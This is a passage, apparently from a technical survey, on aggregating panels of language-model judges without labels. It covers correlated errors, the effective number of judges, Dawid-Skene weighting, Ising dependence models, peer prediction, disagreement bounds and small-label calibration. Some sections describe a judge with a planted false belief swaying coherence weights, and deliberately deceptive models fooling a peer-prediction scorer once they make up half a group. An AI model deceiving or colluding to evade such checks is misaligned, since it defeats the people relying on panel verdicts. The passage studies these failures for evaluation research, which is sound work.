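Coherence weighting can also give a coherent falsehood more influence than a plain average would. Suppose two judges give a true statement a probability of 0.8, but their answers to related questions are slightly inconsistent, with an ι of 0.1. A third judge has a planted false belief, gives the statement 0.05, and is perfectly coherent. With equal weights, the group's answer is 0.55. Under the exponential function at β = 10, the third judge gets 58% of the weight and the group's answer falls to 0.37.

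## Panels of AI judges and other ways to weight them without labels

The judge with the planted false belief misled its group even though the other two judges were right. In a panel of language models, several judges may share the same false belief. Coherence weighting can't detect this because it examines each judge separately. Other label-free methods compare the judges' answers with one another. Another option is to set the weights using a small set of known answers.

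### Why AI judges make the same mistakes

People who guess about the moon landing tend to guess in different ways. AI judges may make the same mistakes, because language models learn from much of the same text, their developers use similar training methods, and the judges on a panel usually get the same prompt. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) lists shared training data, architectures and prompts among the reasons to doubt that AI judges err independently.

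*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard (71 models, 14,042 questions), pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions), they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

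Some of this agreement probably has nothing to do with training, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would mislead independent judges too. The random-choice baseline ignores this. But tempting options alone wouldn't explain why models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so a panel of the strongest available models may be made up of those with the most similar mistakes.

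*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose n judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then

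$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

If the errors were independent, the average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula, from the statistician Leslie Kish, to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the four tests, the models judged how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another. Each of these tests had 1,000 items with 100 human labels apiece, and the most common label counted as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses. Kohli marked each verdict as right or wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges.

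On RewardBench, the average correlation was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

| Test | Average error correlation | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
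| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from simulations in which each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently. When the judges agreed, they were also wrong more often than they would have been if they had voted independently. On MNLI, they were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those.

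Many MNLI items are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may sometimes be a reasonable reading that most of the human annotators didn't choose. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three sentence tests, but the comparison is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable.

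Using judges from different companies didn't make them independent. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Rewording the prompt also made almost no difference, and asking for reasoning first lowered the effective number on MNLI to 1.94. Kohli changed the prompt for all nine judges at once, so didn't test whether giving each judge a different prompt would help.

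The effective number describes the variance of an average, so nine judges with an effective number of two won't necessarily perform exactly like two judges. How much it matters also depends on the error measure. Shared errors worsen majority votes and Brier scores, but not the mean absolute error on true-or-false statements, because averaging doesn't reduce that error.

### Coherence weights and near-copies

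If two judges are near-copies, they have nearly the same ι and get nearly the same weight, so together they have about twice the influence of one.

Suppose three versions of one model each give a true statement a probability of 0.2, and two unrelated models each give it 0.8. If all five are perfectly coherent, they get equal weights and the group's answer is 0.44. Counting the three versions as one judge would give 0.6. If the three versions have an ι of 0.05 and the other two an ι of 0.10, the exponential function at β = 10 lowers the group's answer to 0.37.

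Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of judges. If the weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and every pair of judges has the same correlation, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The effective number of independent judges is largest when the weights are equal. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44, equal weights give 1.99. Weights that in effect keep only three judges, weighted equally, give 1.60. Coherence weighting could still improve the group's answer if the judges it favors make errors small enough to outweigh this loss.

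No weighting can help when every judge is wrong in the same way. On 51 of Kohli's 1,000 MNLI items, all nine judges chose a wrong label, so any positive weights would have produced a wrong verdict.

### Weighting by agreement

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate judges' accuracy from how often they agree. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority verdicts, and estimates each judge's error rates against them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the judges that seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

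A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. Let $c_{12}$ be twice the rate at which judges 1 and 2 agree, minus 1, and define $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$ in the same way. Judge 1's accuracy $p_1$ then satisfies

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\, c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%, the right side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

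The best weight for each vote is then ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85 for the three judges. If judge 1 votes yes and the others vote no, the probability that yes is the right answer is 0.49. The full method estimates separate error rates for each possible right answer.

The method assumes that judges' errors are independent given the right answer, and that most judges do better than chance. It needs the second assumption because judges who are usually right produce the same pattern of agreement as judges who are usually wrong, which is the swapped-worlds problem for a whole panel.

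Near-copies violate the independence assumption. Suppose three judges are each 80% accurate, but the first two are copies that always agree. Each copy agrees with the third judge 68% of the time. The formula then rates the copies as 100% accurate and the third judge as 68% accurate, so the copies decide every question. If all three were equally coherent, coherence weighting would at least give the third judge a third of the total weight.

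In Kohli's tests, Dawid and Skene's method lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%, raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, and made almost no difference on the other two. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires labels, raised accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The best single judge did better than these methods on three of the four tests, but identifying it also required labels.

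### Modeling the dependence

If two identical judges vote yes and a third votes no, and all are 80% accurate, treating them as independent makes the probability of yes 0.80. The correct probability is 0.50, because the two yes votes are really one vote. Balasubramanian and colleagues correct for this kind of double counting with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each combination of votes a probability that depends on the right answer, y:

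$$P(v \mid y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j r_j(y)\, v_j + \sum_{j<k} s_{jk}(y)\, v_j v_k\Big)$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if no, $r_j$ sets how readily judge j votes yes, and $s_{jk}$ sets how strongly judges j and k tend to vote yes together. If the $s_{jk}$ values are the same whether the right answer is yes or no, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights adjusted for dependence. If they differ, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges voted yes together.

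Ignoring dependence between judges can reverse the answer. In one of the researchers' constructed examples, judges 1 and 3 usually vote together. When judge 1 votes no and judges 2 and 3 vote yes, the probability that the right answer is yes is 0.038. A method that assumes independence gives 0.968, even with the correct error rates for each judge. The example is extreme because judges 1 and 3 are usually wrong and this combination of votes occurs only about once in 400 items.

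The researchers also tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three yes-or-no tasks. The table shows the accuracy of the methods, which were all fitted without labels.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model, same dependence for both answers | Ising model, different dependence for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
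| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains count against Kohli's view that the algorithm isn't the bottleneck, although the tasks and judges differ and the comparison leaves out the best single judge.

A dependence model needs many judges and many questions. With four judges, the most flexible version has 21 unknowns, but the 16 possible vote combinations give only 15 independent frequencies to estimate them from. With six judges, it has 43 unknowns and 63 independent frequencies, but estimating those frequencies well took 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled questions.

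Even with plenty of data, we can't tell from the votes alone whether judges agree because they recognize the right answer or because they share some other preference. If most judges prefer long answers, the model could treat "the first answer is longer" as the truth. The probes that learned to detect the word "Banana" failed in a similar way.

### Rewarding answers that help predict others

Peer prediction comes from research on how to reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. They score a model's answer, $A_s$, by how much it helps a separate model, called the expert, predict another model's answer, $A_t$:

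$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

If the expert gives the other model's answer a probability of 0.2 at first and 0.6 after reading $A_s$, the score is ln 3, or about 1.10. If reading $A_s$ instead lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is about −0.69. Adding up these scores over all pairs of models gives a ranking, which someone could turn into weights for a panel.

The method assumes that the models and the expert share the same expectations about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, no model can expect to gain by answering dishonestly while the others are honest. If the expectations differ, the result holds approximately for a large and varied group. The proof concerns incentives, so it applies most directly to models that are trained on the score or try to maximize it. It doesn't cover models that collude.

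In tests on about 37,000 questions, larger Llama models generally scored higher. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Shared misconceptions might explain some of the poor results, because a mistake helps predict the answers of other models that make it too.

Smaller experts were better at detecting deception. An expert could distinguish honest from deceptive answers by models more than 100 times its size, whereas models that judged the answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the other models' answers, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

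The method can fail when many models deceive. In tests on groups of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a Mistral expert with 7 billion parameters scored the deceptive copies higher whenever they made up at least half the group. An expert with 360 million parameters still scored the honest copies higher when half were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three of the four were. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, which would require some labels.

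### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement between judges limits how accurate they can all be, whether or not their errors are independent. If two judges disagree on 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong on each of those questions. Their error rates add up to at least 30%, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. Similarly, a single judge's incoherence sets a minimum for that judge's error.

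*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this idea to verdicts with more than two options. The method checks, for every possible answer key, whether all the judges could reach a required accuracy. If no key allows this, at least one judge must be below that accuracy.

Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) takes as an example 25 comparisons in which GPT-4 and the creators of the benchmark MT-Bench each chose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. It reports that the two graders couldn't both be more than 46% accurate on every type of verdict, but the published counts don't support this. If one grader's verdicts were all correct, the other would be right on 3 of 4 first-answer verdicts, 10 of 18 second-answer verdicts and all 3 ties, which is more than 50% on each. With a different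 answer key, both graders could be right on at least two thirds of each type, so the counts rule out only a requirement stricter than that.

One of the graders agreed with the human experts' votes on only one of the seven ties, so the logical limit was far from the actual accuracy. The method also gives no weights, because it can't show which judge is at fault. Its proofs hold even when judges share errors, but it detects no error when all the judges agree on a wrong answer.

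### Using a few known answers

Even a small labeled set can provide information that these methods lack, such as which judges are usually wrong. If a judge is right on only 30% of yes-or-no questions, reversing its verdicts makes it right on 70%, so a judge that does worse than chance is still useful once its accuracy is known.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested whether to keep every judge or only the most accurate ones, using panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks. Li reserved half the labels in each benchmark for setting the weights. On JudgeBench, a weighted vote of the best three judges was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for all 38. Li then used the labels to fit a calibration curve, which turns the panel's raw score into a probability that should match how often it is right. After this step, the full panel had a lower average logarithmic penalty than the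 best three or best five judges on all four benchmarks. On RewardBench, it reached a penalty of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the best five judges needed more than 300.

Those penalties are surprisingly low. A forecast that puts more than half its probability on the wrong answer gets a penalty of at least ln 2, or 0.693, on that question. The full panel averaged 0.016 on JudgeBench, so it could have made this mistake on at most about 2.3% of the questions. Before calibration, it was wrong on 26%. A calibration curve changes how confident a score is and the threshold between yes and no, but it seldom corrects so many errors. The main text doesn't explain the difference, so the advice to keep every judge needs confirmation.

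*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) found that the number of labels needed depends on how complicated the weighting is. Seven judges who answer yes or no can produce 128 combinations of verdicts. A full table estimates the right answer separately for each combination, so it can represent any dependence between judges, but it needs enough labels to cover the combinations. A weighted vote requires estimating only about one number per judge.

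Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches on four benchmarks with five label budgets each. The simpler methods had a lower squared error in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11 of them. In artificial data where the right answer depended on a combination of six judges' verdicts, the table eventually had the lower error, which fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the labels covered all the combinations.

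The number of labels needed therefore varies. Zhu and colleagues' analysis implies that a table's error depends roughly on M ln M divided by the number of labels, where M is the number of combinations. For 128 combinations, M ln M is about 620. If seven judges can also declare ties, there are 2,187 combinations and M ln M is about 17,000. These figures leave out constants, so they show only how quickly the need for labels grows. Users also need to set some labels aside to choose between methods, because a method can look good by chance on the labels used to fit it.

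### The missing comparison

None of the studies discussed here tested coherence weights on a panel of AI judges against these other methods. Qiu and colleagues came closest, by measuring how well scores from peer prediction and from a consistency-based method correlated with whether answers were correct. Consistency had correlations between −0.02 and 0.15, depending on the size of the model used. Peer prediction did better with the three smallest models, reaching 0.19, but fell to −0.16 with the largest, where consistency reached 0.15. They scored individual answers and didn't use the rules of probability to weight a panel.

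Researchers could test this directly by giving groups of related statements, such as A, B and "A or B", to about nine models from different companies. They would present each statement in a separate call and in several wordings. They would know the correct answers but use them only for scoring. The statements should include common misconceptions, which models are likely to share, and claims about events after the models' training ended, which none could have memorized.

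Each method would then combine the same answers. The comparison should include a plain average, same-question and other-question coherence weights, Dawid and Skene's method, an Ising model, peer prediction, and weights based on about 75 labels. Researchers should repair every judge's probabilities first, as Collins and colleagues did. They should choose β in advance on separate questions, because choosing it afterwards would give coherence weighting an unfair advantage. Methods that accept only yes-or-no verdicts would need a fixed rule for converting the probabilities.

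Adding a second version of one model, with a slightly different prompt, would test how each method handles nearly identical judges. Randomly reassigning the coherence weights among the judges would show how much of any gain depends on which judge gets which weight. The results should also appear separately for questions the majority got wrong, since agreement-based methods are most likely to reinforce the error there and a coherent dissenter could help.

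Such a test would be affordable but large. Detecting an average difference of 0.01 between two methods' Brier scores takes about 800 topics if that difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across topics. With nine judges, three statements and three wordings, that means about 64,800 model calls.
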